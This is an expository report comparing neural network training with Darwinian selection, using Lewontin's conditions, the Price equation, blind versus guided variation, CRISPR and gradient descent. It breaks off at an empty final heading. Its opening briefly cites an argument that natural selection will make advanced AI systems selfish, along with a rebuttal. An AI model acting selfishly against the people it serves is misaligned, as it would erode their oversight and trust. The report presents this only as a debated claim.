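# Whether selection in neural network training counts as Darwinian selection

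## What makes a process Darwinian selection

Developers train a neural network by changing it, often many thousands of times, until it performs well on some measure. People commonly say that training "selects" some networks or behaviours over others, much as natural selection favours some organisms over others. This description makes it easy to infer what training will produce in machines from what evolution produced in animals. Dan Hendrycks, for example, has argued that natural selection will make advanced AI systems selfish, a conclusion that Boudry and Friederich dispute in *The Selfish Machine*. How far such inferences can be trusted depends on how closely training resembles the process Darwin described, which varies between training procedures. Some procedures adjust one network by calculation, while others breed populations of networks. Developers also compare finished models and keep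 the one they like best.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine its output for any input. To train it, developers choose a loss, a formula that scores the network's outputs on a set of examples, with lower scores for better outputs. Some procedures instead use a reward, where higher is better. In a typical training step, the procedure runs the network on a small batch of examples, computes the loss and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. The most common way to choose that change uses the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss changes fastest, computed from the current weights. A training run is the whole sequence of steps, from the starting weights (usually random numbers) to the finished network. This description includes no parents, offspring or deaths, so anyone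 who calls the process Darwinian has to explain what corresponds to them.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The most cited summary of what Darwin's process requires is in the biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which lists three principles. Individuals in a population vary in form, physiology and behaviour. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to future generations. While all three hold, the population will evolve. Fitness here means how many copies or descendants a variant leaves, relative to the average. A population is any set of variants in which the process keeps or copies some more than others.

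Lewontin's third principle, that fitness must be heritable, was too strict. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes a population in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, but everyone in the next generation reproduces equally. The population becomes taller even though no one inherits a fitness advantage. Lewontin's later versions of the principle require only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait itself.

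Much of the appeal of these conditions is their generality. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so it can be genetic or cultural. He did not require competition for scarce resources either. Two strains of bacteria with plenty of food are under natural selection if one divides faster than the other. The conditions can also apply to things other than organisms. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group in which strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, multiplied in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. Copying errors produced mutant strands. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the original strand took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took only 2.0 minutes; without the substance, both doubled every minute. The molecules met the conditions because they varied, multiplied at different rates and passed on their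 differences. By contrast, Lewontin held that the organic molecules that formed on the early Earth without serving as templates for copies could not have undergone natural selection, however much they varied, because they had no heredity.

Lewontin's conditions also do not specify where variation comes from. A few summaries of natural selection require variation to be random, including one that Lewontin wrote with Joseph Fracchia in 1999. Godfrey-Smith leaves this requirement out. In his view, evolution by natural selection can work on variation that is already biased towards improvement, though selection may then explain less of the result. This matters for machine learning, where many procedures compute which change should help before making it.

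A process can meet the conditions for Darwinian selection regardless of who or what does the selecting. Selection by a pigeon breeder who decides which birds may mate meets them as fully as selection by a hawk. Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant for biology, because preference and choice play a causal role in many cases that everyone calls natural. The fact that a human engineer wrote the loss function is therefore not, by itself, a reason to deny that training is Darwinian.

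### Paradigm and marginal cases

Lewontin's conditions are permissive enough to admit many processes that have little in common with the evolution of the eye. Godfrey-Smith addressed this difficulty in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he describes a family of Darwinian processes, some of them paradigm cases and others marginal. He places each population in an abstract "Darwinian space" whose axes are properties that affect how it evolves. Populations that can build new and useful structures over many generations lie towards one corner, and those that meet Lewontin's conditions only barely or in part lie further out.

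Fidelity of copying is one of these axes. A successful variant's advantage disappears within a generation or two if offspring resemble their parents too loosely, but no new variants appear if copying is perfect. Copying in living things falls between these extremes. Boudry and Friederich report that DNA copying initially gets about one in 100,000 chemical letters wrong, and that proofreading and repair then reduce this error rate by at least a factor of a hundred. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they have no source of mutation, even though some spread more than others.

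Selection processes also differ in how smooth their fitness landscapes are. A fitness landscape is a map of all possible variants, with similar variants close together and height representing fitness. On a smooth landscape, a small change to a variant changes its fitness only slightly, and a lineage can improve through many small steps. On a rugged landscape, with many sharp peaks and troughs, even a close neighbour of an excellent variant may have very low fitness, so past success is a poor guide to where the next improvement lies.

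Godfrey-Smith also asks how far success depends on an individual's intrinsic features. If some seeds thrive and reproduce more because they resist drought, the population adapts, since the next generation will resist drought better. Differences in reproduction don't lead to such adaptation when they arise because the wind happened to drop some seeds on good soil, since those seeds pass on no comparable advantage to their descendants.

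Processes also differ in how reproduction and inheritance work. Animals reproduce through a few specialised cells, a division of labour that is less clear in slime moulds. Empires grow at different rates without distinct reproductive events. Inheritance may run only from parent to offspring, or also sideways, as when bacteria exchange genes or a company copies a competitor's idea. The more sideways inheritance there is, the harder it is to say which lineage won. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on how far intelligent agents direct the process, and regard evolution as less paradigmatically Darwinian the more such direction there is.

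A procedure can score high on one axis and low on another, so the question of whether it is Darwinian rarely has a useful yes-or-no answer. An inference from biology is also only as strong as the resemblance it relies on. For example, an argument based on the slow accumulation of small inherited changes applies only to training procedures with lineages in which changes can accumulate, and a procedure can meet Lewontin's conditions without having such lineages.

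### Price's broader notion of selection

George Price wanted a wider concept of selection. In *The Nature of Selection*, written in about 1971 and published posthumously (Price 1995), he observed that scientists use the word "selection" in two senses. In the older sense, to select is to pick a subset from a set, as a shopper picks apples. Darwin's sense is different because offspring are new individuals, not a subset of their parents, and may outnumber them.

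Price joined the two by pairing each member of the starting set with a "package" in the later set. The package may hold the member itself, its copies, its offspring, or nothing. Selection has occurred with respect to some property if the amounts in the packages relate non-randomly to the values of that property in the starting set, so a choice made at random does not count. When a shopper picks seven apples out of twelve, the later set has seven full packages and five empty ones. Taking one book from a shelf is also selection, with every package but one empty. Price also applied this to Mussorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition*, where the starting set is the pictures exhibited and the amount in each package is the number of bars of music the composer wrote about that picture.

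The definition applies whatever causes the result. Price allowed the cause to be natural forces, preference, decisions by an intelligent agent or "optimization calculation", and he counted trial-and-error learning as learning by selection. A developer who trains twenty networks and keeps the best one has selected in this sense.

Godfrey-Smith uses a narrower definition. He considers a population in which individuals of type B die of disease faster than individuals of type A, and nobody reproduces. The proportions of the two types change, which Price counts as selection. Godfrey-Smith's summary of evolution by natural selection excludes this case, because it requires variation that causes different rates of reproduction and that offspring inherit. He admits that this is partly a decision about how broadly to use the term, and that some cases are borderline. *The Nature and Units of Social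 Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) builds on Price's definition but distinguishes two forms, subset selection and generative selection.

Picking a subset of a set doesn't improve the items picked or create new ones. Price pointed out that selection uses up the variation it depends on, so selection in many stages needs some process that keeps producing more. Complex organs evolved through a very long series of such stages. We therefore learn rather little from knowing that a training procedure "selects" in Price's sense unless we also know whether anything reproduces and what renews the variation.

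### The Price equation

Price is better known for a piece of algebra, which Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, derives in a few lines. Suppose that variant *i* makes up a share *q* of the population and has the value *z* for some trait, such as height. Its fitness *w* is its number of descendants divided by the average number, so the mean of *w* over the population is exactly 1. Its descendants may differ from it, and Δz is the average difference, descendants minus parent. In the next generation the descendants of this variant make up a share *qw* and have the average trait value *z* + Δz. The new population mean is therefore the sum of *qw*(*z* + Δz) over all variants. Subtracting the old mean, the sum of *qz*, leaves two pieces: the sum of *q*(*w* − 1)*z* and the sum of *qw*Δz. In standard statistical notation:

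change in mean = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the selection term. It is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more descendants, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when there is no overall tendency either way. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average difference in the trait between descendants and parents, weighted by each parent's fitness.

Three birds are enough to show how it works. Each offspring has a beak half a millimetre smaller than its parent's.

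| Parent's beak (z) | Offspring | Fitness (w) | Beak of each offspring | Difference (Δz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 0 | 0 | none | counts for nothing |
| 10 mm | 1 | 1 | 9.5 mm | −0.5 mm |
| 12 mm | 2 | 2 | 11.5 mm | −0.5 mm |

The parents' mean beak is 10 mm, and since they average one offspring each, fitness equals the number of offspring. The covariance is the mean of *w* times *z*, minus the product of the two means, which is (0 × 8 + 1 × 10 + 2 × 12)/3 − 1 × 10, or +1.33 mm. The transmission term is (0 − 0.5 − 1.0)/3, or −0.5 mm. The two terms add up to +0.83 mm. This matches the offspring's beaks of 9.5, 11.5 and 11.5 mm, whose mean of 10.83 mm is 0.83 mm above the parents' mean.

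The selection and transmission terms can vary independently. If every bird left one offspring, the selection term would be zero, but the mean would still fall by half a millimetre because of transmission. If the birds instead reproduced as in the original example but their offspring had beaks 1.33 mm smaller than their parents', the two terms would cancel. The mean would stay at 10 mm even though the birds vary, differ in fitness and have offspring that resemble them. Godfrey-Smith credits the philosopher Robert Brandon with a counterexample of this kind to the claim that Lewontin's conditions are always sufficient for change.

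The word "selection" can be used in two senses. *Natural Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a "focused" usage in which the word names a single term in a formalism, such as the covariance in Price's equation. In a broader sense, it names the whole cycle of variation, differential reproduction and inheritance that Lewontin's conditions describe. The claim that training involves selection may be true in the focused sense but doubtful in the broader one.

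The Price equation cannot by itself establish whether a process is Darwinian, because it is an identity that holds for any two populations whose members can be matched. In *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, Frank (2017) illustrates the equation with the shares of travellers who go by car or by train. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) derives from it a general formula that covers natural selection and the main methods of training neural networks, and states that the formula is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. In *The Mathematics of Evolution*, LaGatta (2022) reports that Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield criticised the equation as a mere tautology, and that Frank replied that this is a strength. Both sides are partly right, because the equation is useful for separating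 the sources of a change, but fitting a training run to it is no evidence that the run resembles biological evolution.

The Price equation does not show what causes a trait to spread. Price gave the example of a prospector who picks out ore samples by the visible glint of gold. If silver occurs alongside the gold, the chosen samples will also be rich in silver, and the covariance between silver content and being chosen will be positive, even though silver played no part in the choice. In biology this is called hitchhiking, where a trait that does nothing for fitness spreads because organisms inherit it together with one that does. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds the requirement that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait help cause the differences in reproduction.

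Even the division into two terms is partly a convention. Suppose the 10 mm and 12 mm birds had offspring just like themselves, and only the childless 8 mm bird was disposed to have smaller-beaked young. The equation as given attributes the whole +1.33 mm change to selection, because a parent without offspring transmits nothing. Another version averages the inheritance bias over all parents regardless of fitness, which gives −0.17 mm for inheritance and +1.50 mm for selection. The total is the same, and Godfrey-Smith finds neither version superior in principle. Predicting further ahead takes still more information, as Frank's 1995 paper explains, because the equation yields the next generation's mean but not the covariance needed to calculate the mean for the generation after that.

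### Four questions for any training procedure

The first question in comparing a training procedure with evolution is what the population is. It might consist of whole networks, or of the different answers one network gives to the same question, and some procedures have no obvious population. The second question is how variation arises, and in particular whether a change is more likely to occur because it would help. The third is what is inherited, which may be an exact copy of the weights, a set of training settings, or only a tendency to behave in a certain way. The fourth is what selects. A formula, a rival network, a developer's judgement or a paying customer might determine which variants survive, and each could favour different traits.

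## Blind variation, guided variation and Lamarckian inheritance

Biologists usually describe mutations, the DNA changes that supply evolution with new variants, as random. Many training procedures instead calculate which changes to make. Whether this sets them apart from Darwinian evolution depends on what "random" means and whether selection requires randomness.

### What biologists mean by random mutation

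Biologists call mutations random even though some are more likely than others. Merlin (2010) points out in *Evolutionary Chance Mutation* that geneticists knew by the 1940s that some genes mutate far more often than others. After the discovery of DNA's structure, they also found sites at least ten times as mutable as others. Stretches rich in cytosine, one of DNA's four bases, mutate more often because cytosine is unstable. Ultraviolet light tends to alter stretches where thymine, another base, repeats.

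Variation is blind if its chance of arising does not depend on whether it would improve performance. Biologists regard mutation as blind in this sense. Heat, for example, can cause mutations, but it doesn't preferentially cause those that help an organism tolerate heat. Guided variation is biased towards changes expected to improve performance, before the variant itself is tested.

In 1997, the philosopher Roberta Millstein counted a mutation as directed only if environmental stress specifically causes it in an exclusively adaptive way. Merlin adapts this definition into two conditions. A directed mutation must be more probable in an environment where it helps than in one where it doesn't. It must also be clearly more probable than harmful or neutral mutations in the same environment. Merlin counts a mutation that fails either condition as a chance mutation.

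One of the hardest cases for this view involves a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that can't make the nutrient leucine because one of its genes is faulty. When Wright and colleagues starved these bacteria of leucine, the mutation rate rose in the group of genes for making it. Mutations that repaired the faulty gene therefore became more frequent just when the bacteria needed them. According to Merlin, starvation switches these genes on, and the cell must separate the two strands of DNA to read them, which exposes the strands to damage. This raises the rate of useless and harmful mutations throughout the group, as well as the rate of the repair. Merlin counts the repair as a chance mutation because, although it is more likely when it is useful, it is no more likely than other mutations in the same place.

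The classic evidence for blind mutation comes from an experiment that Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published in 1943. They grew separate cultures of *E. coli* and spread them on plates containing a virus that kills the bacteria. If contact with the virus made some cells resistant, each culture should have had roughly the same number of survivors. If resistance arose by chance while the cultures were growing, most should have had few survivors, and a few in which it arose early should have had very many. The counts were uneven in this way, which suggested that the mutations had appeared before they were useful. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues repeated the test and claimed to have overturned the result, but Merlin finds that supporters of directed mutation never produced a compelling demonstration.

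Blind variation can still influence the direction of evolution. *A new evolutionary cause, and some implications*, on the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis website, notes that simple biases in mutation, such as a tendency to swap one DNA letter for a chemically similar one, affect which molecular changes contribute to adaptation. An animal's existing body also limits what mutations can do to it, so a lineage that has evolved half a wing is unlikely to produce an arm in the same place. Such biases shape the supply of variation, meaning which variants tend to arise, and how often, before selection acts. They don't make variation guided, because they don't depend on what would be useful now.

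### Campbell's thesis and its critics

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought follows the same pattern as evolution, which he called blind variation and selective retention. People produce ideas without knowing which will work, test them and keep the ones that do. Campbell's main reason was that a real gain in knowledge has to go "beyond the limits of foresight or prescience", since people can't foresee an answer that nobody has yet. The philosopher Karl Popper held a similar view of science.

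Critics replied that people rarely guess blindly. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, gives the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry made some structures much more likely to occur to him than others, and he used the same knowledge to judge whether the ring was right. In 1972 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin had called variation and selection "coupled" when the factors that produce variants are related to the factors that determine which survive, and "decoupled" otherwise. By this standard, mutation is decoupled from selection and Kekulé's thinking was partly coupled to it.

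Kronfeldner thinks the argument has lasted so long because "blind" has at least three meanings. It can mean random, with all variants equally likely; undirected, as biologists use the word; or unjustified, meaning that whoever produces an idea does not know in advance whether it is good. Campbell adopted the last meaning in 1974, after complaints that his earlier usage was unclear.

With that meaning, the Kekulé example does not refute his thesis, because even an expert's guess may be wrong. But Kronfeldner objects that this also makes the thesis trivial, since nobody denies that ideas can fail. The definition has the same problem in machine learning, where a step along the gradient would count as blind because it can make a network worse if it is too large. A definition that groups calculated steps with random mutations does not help compare training with evolution, so the biologists' meaning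 is more useful for that purpose.

### Two claims that "Lamarckian" runs together

People often call guided variation Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. According to Koonin and Wolf (2009), in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, Lamarck believed that evolution happens mainly because organisms acquire beneficial changes non-randomly, especially by using their organs, and pass them on to their offspring. This view combines two claims, that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lifetimes and that new variation tends towards what organisms need.

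Either claim can be true without the other. If lizards that had lost their tails in accidents produced tailless young, they would be passing on an acquired trait, but one that had nothing to do with their needs. This report uses "Lamarckian inheritance" only for the passing on of acquired traits, and treats guided variation as a separate property. The two properties give four combinations:

| | Parents do not pass on acquired traits | Parents pass on acquired traits |
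|---|---|---|
| **Blind variation** | A DNA copying error happens to make a bacterium's offspring resistant to a virus they have never met. | A bacterium inserts randomly chosen DNA into its own genome, and its descendants inherit the insertion (type II-A CRISPR). |
| **Guided variation** | Engineers redesign a car to use less fuel. Wear and repairs on existing cars do not carry over to the new model. | A cook works out how to improve a dish and teaches apprentices the improved version. A bacterium inserts mainly viral DNA, and its descendants inherit it (type I-E CRISPR). |

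Culture can also combine inheritance of acquired traits with blind variation, as when a cook makes a mistake with a sauce, likes the result and passes on the new recipe. *New memes can emerge both randomly and in a targetted way*, on the Frozen Evolution website, makes the same point about memes, or units of culture, and contrasts accidental changes with animals' purposeful attempts to reach food placed too high.

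Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who modelled cultural change mathematically, argued in 1985 that cultural variation is usually guided. As Kronfeldner summarises their view, people apply various criteria when they think, so their ideas may already be biased towards usefulness before anyone else chooses whether to copy them. Kronfeldner adds that this leaves open how each person arrived at the idea. For example, a cook might try twenty random changes to a recipe in private and teach apprentices only the best one. The apprentices would then receive guided variation that the cook had produced by blind variation and selection. Whether variation counts as blind or guided therefore depends on the population being considered, and any claim about it should specify which one.

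### CRISPR immunity as a test case

CRISPR, an immune system in many bacteria, provides examples of both blind and guided variation. A bacterium inserts pieces of foreign DNA, such as viral DNA, into a particular stretch of its genome and uses them to recognise and destroy the same virus later. Its descendants inherit both the pieces and the immunity. Koonin and Wolf (2016), in *Just how Lamarckian is CRISPR-Cas immunity*, compare how different versions of the system determine which DNA is inserted.

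In *Streptococcus thermophilus*, which has the type II-A version, the choice of DNA appears to be random. Most cells that insert a piece of DNA take it from their own genome, then attack themselves and die. The few that happen to insert viral DNA survive and multiply. When researchers disabled the enzyme that cuts DNA, so that cells that would have died stayed alive, the overwhelming majority of the inserted pieces came from the bacteria's own genome.

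*E. coli*, which has the type I-E version of CRISPR, inserts far more foreign DNA than its own (100 to 1,000 times more in one experiment). It takes most of its pieces from places where DNA copying has stalled, and small pieces of foreign DNA that copy themselves rapidly have many more such places than the bacterium's own genome. It also takes new pieces much more readily from DNA that partly matches a piece it already holds. Together, these mechanisms make useful insertions far more common than useless ones without requiring the bacterium to anticipate anything.

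Koonin and Wolf consider the type II-A version Darwinian and the type I-E version Lamarckian, with a continuum between them. *Striving for clarity about the “Lamarckian” nature of CRISPR-Cas systems* (2019) disputes the label. It distinguishes three senses in which the mechanism might be Lamarckian and argues that only the strongest, in which the inheritance of acquired traits is directed at a goal, would be hard to explain in Darwinian terms. Koonin and Wolf don't claim that bacteria have goals, and they say that the guiding mechanisms evolved. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "Lamarckian". Both versions pass on acquired traits, and the experiments show that they differ greatly in how guided the variation is.

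### How to measure guidance

The experiment on *Streptococcus* also shows how to test for guided variation in general. Earlier studies had looked at pieces of DNA that had already spread through the population. These insertions appeared well chosen because the cells with harmful ones had died. Testing for guidance requires examining the proposed changes before any selection and checking whether, on average, they would improve performance.

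For a neural network, this test has a simple mathematical form. Let *g* be the gradient of performance, which points uphill, and let *δ* be a small proposed change to the weights. To a first approximation, the change in performance is the dot product *g* · *δ*, which is positive if the change points uphill, negative if it points downhill and zero if it runs along the slope. The expected gain over all proposals is therefore

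expected gain ≈ *g* · E(*δ*)

where E(*δ*) is the average proposed change. If the proposals are symmetric random noise, each change is exactly as likely as its opposite. The average change is then zero, and so is the expected gain. A gradient step of size *η* always proposes *δ* = *ηg*, and its expected gain is *η*|*g*|², which is positive unless the slope is flat. (If developers measure a loss instead, the step goes in the opposite direction and the loss falls by the corresponding amount.)

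Suppose that a network has only two weights and *g* = (3, 4), whose length |*g*| is 5. With *η* = 0.01, the gradient step is (0.03, 0.04) and the gain is 3 × 0.03 + 4 × 0.04, or 0.25. A blind procedure might choose with equal probability among four steps of the same length:

| Proposed change | Gain in performance |
|---|---|
| (0.03, 0.04) | +0.25 |
| (−0.03, −0.04) | −0.25 |
| (0.04, −0.03) | 0 |
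| (−0.04, 0.03) | 0 |

The average gain from the four changes is zero, but if the procedure tries all four and keeps the best, it ends up 0.25 higher, just as it does after the gradient step. This improvement comes from discarding the other three variants, so it belongs to the selection term of the Price equation, whereas the gain from a gradient step belongs to the transmission term.

Guidance can also be partial. If the uphill change occurred half the time and the other three shared the remaining half equally, the average gain would be about 0.08, a third of the gain from the gradient step. Dividing the expected gain by the gain from an equally long step straight uphill gives a scale on which symmetric noise scores 0, this mixture one third and a gradient step 1. Kronfeldner likewise treats guidance as a matter of degree, but rejects the phrase "degrees of blindness" because undirected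 variation is the absence of any coupling.

A positive score does not prove guidance, however. Suppose that mutation tends to increase the first weight for chemical reasons unrelated to performance. The average change will point uphill whenever a larger first weight happens to help. The philosopher Elliott Sober's definition of directed mutation, which Kronfeldner adopts, excludes such luck. A mutation from version A of a gene to version *a* is directed only if it is more frequent than the reverse mutation, and is so because *a* is fitter. One can test for this dependence on fitness by reversing the objective. A gradient step then reverses too, while the chemical bias still increases the first weight and now points downhill.

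Variation can have a negative score without being aimed at harm. Near a performance peak, almost any change makes performance worse, so even symmetric noise lowers it on average. The first-order approximation misses this because it treats the slope as constant. For independent noise of variance *σ*² in each weight, the next term in the expected gain is *σ*²/2 times the sum of the curvatures along all the weights, which is negative at a peak. The test therefore works best when the changes are small or when the same proposals are compared under different objectives.

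No one can calculate a gradient for DNA or ideas, but a version of the test still applies. A process passes if useful variants arise more often than they would if usefulness made no difference. Type I-E CRISPR passes easily, and type II-A seems to fail. The starved *E. coli* also fail, because their mutations become more frequent where a repair is needed, but each mutation is no more likely to be a repair. More frequent mutation may still help a population adapt, but only because it gives selection more variants to act on.

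### Whether every guide comes from earlier blind trials

Campbell's answer to examples like Kekulé's was that the guide must itself have come from earlier blind variation and selection. *The Principle of Blind Variation* gives the everyday example of someone facing a practical problem, who doesn't try things at random because they already have some idea of what will work. They got this idea from earlier trial and error, by remembering what succeeded and what failed. On this view, all cases of "non-blindness" should have the same kind of explanation. CRISPR fits the claim rather well, since Koonin and Wolf think that its guiding mechanisms evolved together with the machinery for repairing DNA.

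*Without Miracles* argues that the claim could be shown to be false, because it is not true by definition. People could conceivably gain knowledge through prayer, or by passively absorbing associations from their surroundings, and researchers can look for adapted complexity that arises without selection. But the claim is testable only if its defenders would accept a counterexample. If they explain everything that guides variation by assuming an earlier blind stage that nobody has observed, no discovery can count against the claim.

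One such assumption, suggested by the mathematician Henri Poincaré and later by the psychologist Dean Simonton, is that the mind combines ideas blindly below awareness before a promising one surfaces. If so, sudden insights should be more common after a longer break from a problem, because the hidden process has had more time. In experiments by Seifert and colleagues (1995), which Kronfeldner describes, a longer break alone did not make insights more common. Insights became considerably more likely when people had reached an impasse and then came across a chance clue during the break. Kronfeldner accepts that this doesn't rule out a hidden blind process, but sees no good evidence for one. Simonton dropped the explicit model of blind variation in 2005.

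Even if every guide did have a blind origin, the variation it produces now need not be blind. Edward Stein and Peter Lipton argued in 1989 that existing knowledge limits new ideas as half a wing limits future mutations, so both biases are ordinary effects of past selection. Kronfeldner replies that this confuses two different kinds of bias. Half a wing is a legacy of past environments, and does not make a mutation more likely because it suits the present one. A scientist's knowledge is also a legacy of past selection, but it is part of the present selective environment too, since the scientist uses it to judge new ideas. It therefore makes acceptable ideas more likely to arise.

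Kronfeldner's argument is stronger. A traveller who uses a map to walk straight to a well is not wandering blindly, even if the explorers who drew the map had once done so. Campbell may be right about where guides come from, and a guide shaped by past success can mislead when conditions change, but neither point shows that present variation is blind.

### Whether selection requires blind variation

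Campbell held that variation must be blind in any process that yields new knowledge. Neither Price's definition of selection nor Godfrey-Smith's account of natural selection requires this. Kronfeldner describes a "wide" Darwinism that requires only that some sorting process, such as selection, remains necessary. This excludes only complete coupling, where every new variant is already the right one.

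Whether paradigm Darwinian selection requires undirected variation is more contested. Kronfeldner's "narrow" Darwinism, the version in standard biology textbooks, includes undirected variation. Merlin also defends the view that mutations are undirected, but as a claim about how they actually arise, without holding that directed mutation is physically impossible. Boudry and Friederich's emphasis on intelligent direction also supports requiring undirected variation. Buskes (2013) disagrees, arguing that cultural evolution is essentially Darwinian despite Lamarckian inheritance and guided variation. A strict requirement would also exclude Darwin's own later theory, since by Koonin and Wolf's account he gave the inheritance of acquired traits a substantial role in later editions of *On the Origin of Species*.

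The best answer is that selection does not require blind variation, but the paradigm case of selection does. Darwin's explanation of adaptation is remarkable because variation does not favour what organisms need, so the fit between organisms and their surroundings has to come from selection. The more guided the variation is, the more the guidance explains that fit, and the less selection does. A *Streptococcus* population becomes immune because most of the bacteria that inserted the wrong DNA died. In *E. coli*, the way the cell picks the DNA it inserts explains much of the immunity, and far fewer cells have to die.

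## Gradient descent on a single network

Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent, which calculates every change from the slope of the loss. Gradient descent scores close to 1 on the scale of guidance described above. It also works on one network at a time, so it has no obvious population to select from. Still, some researchers have derived gradient descent from models of mutation and selection, and others look for a competing population inside the network.

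### One training step

The usual version is stochastic gradient descent, named after the random choice of examples for each batch. The procedure computes the average loss on a batch and how fast that loss would change if each weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight in the direction that would lower the loss. The learning rate, which developers choose, sets how far a weight moves for a given rate of change.

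The method for finding the slopes is called backpropagation. It starts at the output and works back through the network, multiplying rates of change along the way. Take a network with only two weights, *u* and *v*, which multiplies its input *x* by *u* and the result by *v*. Suppose that *u* = 0.5, *v* = 1, the input is 2 and the correct answer is 3. The output is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1, and if the loss is the squared error, it equals 4. The slopes follow in three stages:

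- The loss changes with the output at a rate of 2 × (1 − 3) = −4.
- The output changes with *v* at a rate of *ux* = 1, so the loss changes with *v* at a rate of −4.
- The output changes with *u* at a rate of *vx* = 2, so the loss changes with *u* at a rate of −8.

With a learning rate of 0.01, *v* rises to 1.04 and *u* to 0.58. The output is now about 1.21 and the loss has fallen to 3.22. In a network with billions of weights, one backward pass gives the slope for all of them.

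Different examples can move the weights in different directions. If the input is 1 and the correct answer is 0, the slopes at the starting weights are 0.5 for *v* and 1 for *u*, so this example alone would lower both weights. In a batch containing both examples, the slopes average −1.75 and −3.5, so the weights rise by less than before. Each batch therefore gives the slope for the whole data set plus sampling noise. Frank notes that the variance of this noise is inversely proportional to the batch size. The noise is a source of blind variation, but the procedure keeps the new weights without testing them first.

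### A population of one

In the Price equation, the population before this step is one network with *v* = 1, and the population after it is one network with *v* = 1.04. The network leaves one descendant, which is also the average number, so its fitness is exactly 1. Fitness can't covary with anything when it has only one value, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole change of 0.04. The same holds for every weight and every step of the run. Lewontin's first condition, that individuals in the population vary, also fails. Large training runs often keep copies of the network on many chips, but this makes no difference as long as the copies stay identical.

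A bad step shows the lack of selection more plainly. If the learning rate in the example were 1 instead of 0.01, *v* would jump to 5 and *u* to 8.5. The output would be 85, and the loss would rise from 4 to 6,724. Gradient descent would keep these weights and calculate the next step from them. If a developer noticed the problem and went back to an earlier copy, the developer would be doing the selecting.

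One response is to drop the requirement for a population. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) describes a broader process that needs only one changing system. The system's features must vary randomly, some of its states must last longer than others, and each state must resemble recent ones in how long it lasts. Arthur's example, adapted from Richard Dawkins, is a lock with 23 wheels, each showing a letter. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take around 10²⁵ years to produce a particular phrase. If each wheel stops once it shows the right letter, the expected time is at most about ten minutes. The lock improves cumulatively without being copied. Arthur accepts that this isn't natural selection in Lewontin's sense, and presents Lewontin's process as one case of the broader one.

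Arthur includes neural networks among his examples, but gradient descent fits his conditions poorly. It calculates most of each change instead of drawing it at random. Weights tend to change little where the slope of the loss is gentle, but the slope can be gentle where the loss is high as well as at a minimum, so a state that lasts need not be a good one. His conditions better fit a procedure in which a developer makes random changes to a single network and keeps those that pass a test.

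### Random mutation that follows the gradient

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed such a procedure. It adds a small random number to every weight, computes the new loss, and keeps the change if the loss has not risen. If the loss has risen by an amount ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old weights. The test becomes stricter as β increases, from accepting every change when β is zero to rejecting every change that raises the loss when β is infinite.

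A network with one weight is enough to show why this follows the gradient. Suppose that the loss rises with the weight at a slope *g*, and that each mutation adds or subtracts a small amount *s* with equal probability. Subtracting *s* lowers the loss, so that change always stays. Adding *s* raises the loss by about *gs*, and the change stays with a probability of about 1 − *βgs*. The average movement is therefore

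½(−*s*) + ½*s*(1 − *βgs*) = −½*βs*²*g*

This is a gradient descent step with a learning rate of ½*βs*². Whitelam and colleagues prove the same for any number of weights, with the variance of the mutations in place of *s*². In the limit of very small mutations, the network follows gradient descent plus random noise, and averaging over many independent runs removes the noise. When β is infinite, the average step still points straight downhill, but its length depends on the size of the mutations, not on the steepness of the slope.

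They also tested how small the mutations need to be. They trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave, once by gradient descent and 1,000 times by mutation. The average of the mutated networks closely followed the path of gradient descent, except for some discrepancy in the largest weights. A deeper network with 7,489 parameters gave the same result. With larger mutations the paths separated, although the network could still learn. It would stop learning if the mutations were very large. In a test with a finite β, single runs looked little like gradient descent, even though their average matched it.

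Whitelam and colleagues point out that if the two procedures produce the same networks, those networks will also perform equally well on new examples. For predicting what training produces, this would matter more than whether either procedure counts as Darwinian. However, the experiments used small networks and smooth curves, and the proof treats the loss as a fixed function of the weights. Training on random batches adds noise that depends on the data and is usually stronger in some directions than in others, whereas mutation adds equal noise in every direction.

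Even where the paths match, they fall under different terms of the Price equation, as in the earlier example of four trial steps. Each mutation briefly creates a population of two, the old network and the mutant, and progress comes from discarding one of them.

Evolution and gradient descent also differ in efficiency. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that evolution becomes gradient descent under a few assumptions, and that backpropagation is a far more efficient way to calculate the same update. Geometry illustrates the difference. In a space with *N* dimensions, a random step typically has only about 1/√*N* of its length along the gradient, and the rest of the step is sideways movement. That fraction is about 1/87 for the network with 7,489 parameters and about 1/32,000 for one with a billion.

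### The assumptions behind the equivalence

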